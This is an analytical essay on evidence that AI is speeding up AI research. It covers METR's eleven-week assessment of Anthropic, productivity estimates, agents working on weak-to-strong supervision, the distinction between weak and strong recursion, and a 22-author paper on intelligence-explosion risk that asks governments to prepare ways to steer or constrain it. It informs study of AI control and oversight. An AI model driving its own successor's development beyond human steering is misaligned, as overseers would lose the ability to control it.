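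Anthropic also reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code as they did before coding agents, and that Claude writes more than 80% of it. The company concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, in a note for METR (2026), tried to work out what it implies for research. In one standard formula, a researcher's output is

output = code^β × everything else^(1−β)

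where β is the share of working time that went on coding before AI. If β is one half, eight times as much code makes a researcher 2.8 times as productive, even if AI helps with nothing else. If β is a quarter, the factor is only 1.7. Kwa assumes that a line of the new code is worth as much as a line of the old. That could easily be wrong, because AI systems can write long programs where short ones would do.

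Making researchers faster doesn't speed up progress by the same factor, because research also needs compute. When it released Mythos, Anthropic estimated that the overall speedup was well below twofold. The model's system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model, attributes the advances behind Mythos to human research, "not AI assistance", in a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3*. Anthropic had interviewed the people who made the advances, but gave the details only to outside reviewers. If the company is right, AI assistance contributed little to one of its biggest recent jumps in capability.

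In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning it does the work with only high-level human supervision. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share rose from 1% to 26% between March and August. One commentator extrapolated this to near-complete automation by the end of 2027. But the index covers only a few months, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people tend to hand over the easiest work first.

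Even if AI's 26% share of the work took no time, the rest would take as long as before, and the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speedup must come mostly from AI helping people with the work they still lead.

### Who chooses the problem

One project in April 2026 came closer to independent research. The task was to find ways for a weak AI system to supervise the training of a stronger one, which matters for controlling AI systems more capable than people. Researchers scored each method by how much it closed the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. According to Clubic's *L'IA qui crée l'IA*, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in a week, and a group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about 16,300 euros.

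The agents had about ten times as many working hours as two people have in a week, so the comparison doesn't establish that they were better researchers hour for hour. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score the answers, which is often the hard part. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, the main gap that Anthropic still sees between Claude and its researchers is the judgement to decide which problems are worth solving, which the company calls "research taste".

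Kirgis and colleagues gave agents more freedom in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They took research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers and asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to answer them. The agents did all the engineering successfully, but the original authors, who knew the questions best, rejected both of the resulting papers. Two cases are very few, and people who have already written a paper on a question may judge a different one harshly. Reviewers at the leading conferences also reject most human-written papers.

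Chan and colleagues cite a more favourable case, in which an automated system came up with ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop attached to a major conference. Workshops usually accept papers more readily than the conference itself.

Human checking may become a limit before human judgement does. Clubic reports that Claude writes code faster than Anthropic's engineers can review it, so review now slows the whole process. This is the pattern of a growth spurt, in which the part AI hasn't sped up sets the pace. Anthropic has begun to automate review too, but it estimates that an automated reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

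### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

All these figures come from a company's own reports or from small experiments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was an outside attempt to check how much Anthropic's AI R&D had sped up.

A small team worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. The team saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys and spending on running AI agents, and it interviewed about 15 employees. Its main conclusion is that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the team as saying it would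 not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The team found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the result varies a good deal with the choice of models and method. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the lower figure that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model, before METR added Anthropic's newer, unreleased models.

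| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 to 3 plausible) |
| Anthropic's index, with unreleased models | 1.9 times |
| Anthropic's index, as published with Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| Other ways of analysing the test scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

The figure of 1.4 suggests that part of the speedup was Anthropic catching up with its rivals. Ramez Naam had made this argument about Mythos in April. He found that the model broke the trend of earlier Claude models but not the industry's, because Claude had gone from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead. Catching up is usually easier than leading, because some of the ideas are already known. The METR team listed an unusually slow start by Anthropic among the reasons its estimate might be too high. But the lower figure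 doesn't show that AI helped less, because the other companies use AI in their research too.

The cause of the speedup is harder to establish than its size. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have risen to only 1.2 times its old level. AI would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI.

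Anthropic's staff gave much higher numbers in informal polls. Users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People answered them without much thought, and a person who works faster doesn't speed up the company by the same amount. The polls may still be consistent with the main finding. If thinking has a weight of one third in research and compute has the rest, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, twelve times as much thinking makes research only about 2.3 times as fast.

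In interviews, staff told METR that the speedup came mainly from AI assisting researchers, not from research that AI did alone, though there were signs that independent work would soon matter more. The team saw no limit in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress within twelve months, but it was not confident in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible limits several times as new information came in.

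Outsiders still have to trust the team more than is comfortable. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public, and METR states that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision. He accepted that the cuts made the work harder to check, but said that publishing what drives the speedup would risk giving other developers a roadmap. That is a sensible reason to keep the methods secret, but it means outsiders can't tell whether the speedup came from algorithms that any developer could use, better data, or running far more AI agents.

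The finding doesn't show that the loop sustains itself either. A company that adopts a good tool may double its pace once and then stay at the new level. To pass the threshold of roughly 15% more research productivity per index point, the loop would have to speed up research enough with each model improvement that the next one comes even faster. Two average rates, one before October 2025 and one after, aren't enough to show whether that is happening. Public tests may not settle the question soon, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

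### Anthropic's changing account

Anthropic sets its own threshold for such a speedup in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links its precautions to what its models can do. The threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress" caused by AI. The company's statements about how close it is to that threshold have changed quickly.

In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that a catastrophe from its models automating research was very unlikely. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and accepted the conclusion but not the evidence for it. METR said that the staff survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also said that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it. By the autumn, METR believed this was happening.

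In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling of its pace. That month's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 times or more. Then, a few days before METR published its assessment, Anthropic amended the filing for its planned public share sale to warn investors that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatic acceleration.

These two statements are compatible. A speedup of at least 1.5 times could already have been close to 2, and new models arrived between the two statements. The Indian Express reports that one unreleased model finished training in August or September and another in September or October. A company also can't know that a doubling is "sustained" until it has lasted for a while. The two documents also serve different purposes. A company selling shares has a legal reason to warn of anything that might go wrong, while declaring that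 it has crossed a safety threshold would commit it to act.

But there are also signs that Anthropic was slow to recognise the change. METR's team, which had seen both the public and private versions of the company's August risk report, judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and said that the threshold for dramatic acceleration itself seemed to have been crossed. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where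 it stands against the policy.

METR's team did not expect this result, and neither did Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The team's surprise gives the finding some extra weight, because they were not looking to confirm what they already believed.

### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, thinks people have read too much into such findings. On his blog Hyperdimensional, he uses the term "weak recursion" for a technology helping to make more and better versions of itself, as when smiths used iron tools to make better iron and railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, a technology would plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own, which as far as he knows has never happened. He considers METR's assessment good evidence of weak recursion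 and sees almost no evidence of the strong kind.

He asks who specifies the "well-specified tasks", and suspects that it is usually human researchers working towards goals that managers have set. The rest of the record supports this. People chose the problems for AlphaEvolve, the test of training code and the agents that worked on supervising stronger models, and Anthropic's staff described AI mostly as an assistant.

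Ball also observes that training compute is not the only kind that matters. Anthropic's agents write code, design experiments and produce training data on the chips that it uses to run models, and every leading company has enormously expanded its supply of these chips since METR's baseline period. Because the acceleration at Anthropic took place while the supply of chips was growing fast, it can't show that a software-only loop, where hardware stays fixed, is at work. It could show that a loop that includes buying chips is getting stronger.

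However, Ball distinguishes weak from strong recursion by who is in charge, not by how fast progress is. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, progress can accelerate by itself while people still do much of the work, as long as each gain in AI adds enough to their output. Weak recursion could therefore cross the threshold for an explosion without becoming strong. Railways and iron didn't cross it, but a new railway did little to help anyone invent a better locomotive, whereas AI now helps with the inventing, even if people decide what to invent. Ball accepts that weak recursion could make progress over the next year faster than ever before, and that this would make the most capable systems more dangerous.

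### OpenAI's research tasks and the example of mathematics

OpenAI also reports that practically every part of the company uses AI assistance, and that agents help train, evaluate and secure its future models. It says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher, which it aims to have by March 2028. But Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of the company's debugging tasks, which come from real research and take experienced people hours or days to finish.

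Naam gives this more weight in his September article, "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?" He reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat while its scores on other tests were rising. If he is right, the company's models were improving at most things but not much at the work that the loop depends on. Tests based on problems that held up a company's own researchers measure that work more directly than a general index does.

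These tests are also strict. A model that can't solve a whole problem alone fails them, even if it could write code that lets a person solve the problem in half the time. At Anthropic, this kind of help seems to have produced most of the speedup. Naam's reading therefore counts heavily against the idea that AI can already do research without people, but much less against the idea that it makes researchers faster.

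The cases so far give some support to Dwarkesh Patel's view that AI research is checkable in the same way as mathematics. AlphaEvolve, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the test of training code all succeeded on problems with an automatic score. But checking takes far more computation in AI research. A computer can conclusively verify a formal proof in seconds or minutes, while testing a new training method requires training a model, often a large one.

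Kirgis and colleagues' result points to another difference. The original authors had to decide whether a paper said something worth knowing, which no program can score. Mathematicians face the same question when they choose what to prove. Patel's comparison works best for research with a fixed target, such as a lower loss or a shorter training run, and much of the measured progress in algorithms was toward such targets.

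### The paper by 22 researchers

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues argued that an intelligence explosion should be taken seriously. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. The company researchers know more about their employers than outsiders do, but they also have a stake in them. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of progress into months or less. This does not require infinite growth or full autonomy from humans.

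In their account, AI has not yet raised productivity enough to start an intelligence explosion, but newer systems are probably getting close. They mention tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. Once AI does all the research, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the number of AI researchers a hundredfold within months or years. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

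Whether this would overcome the growing difficulty of research depends on r. The paper takes central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from Ho and Whitfill's work on three fields. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

The condition that nothing else gets in the way matters a great deal, because Ho and Whitfill's central estimates fell below 1 once they corrected for a fixed supply of chips. Chan and colleagues treat compute as a separate obstacle and call the evidence on it mixed, because nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. They also acknowledge the length of training runs and the supply of data as obstacles. After 2028, the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress.

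The disagreement between the paper and its critics is less about the evidence, which is thin, than about what to do until there is more. Ball wants to keep people in control of AI companies without restricting the use of AI in research. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare ways to steer or constrain an intelligence explosion before it begins, because there would be no time to design them once it was underway.

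Ball and Chan both want more disclosure. Ball supports placing outside evaluators inside the largest companies. Chan and colleagues propose that developers report standard figures to governments and auditors, including how they divide their research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu had to guess those figures when they tried to measure whether thinking can replace experiments.
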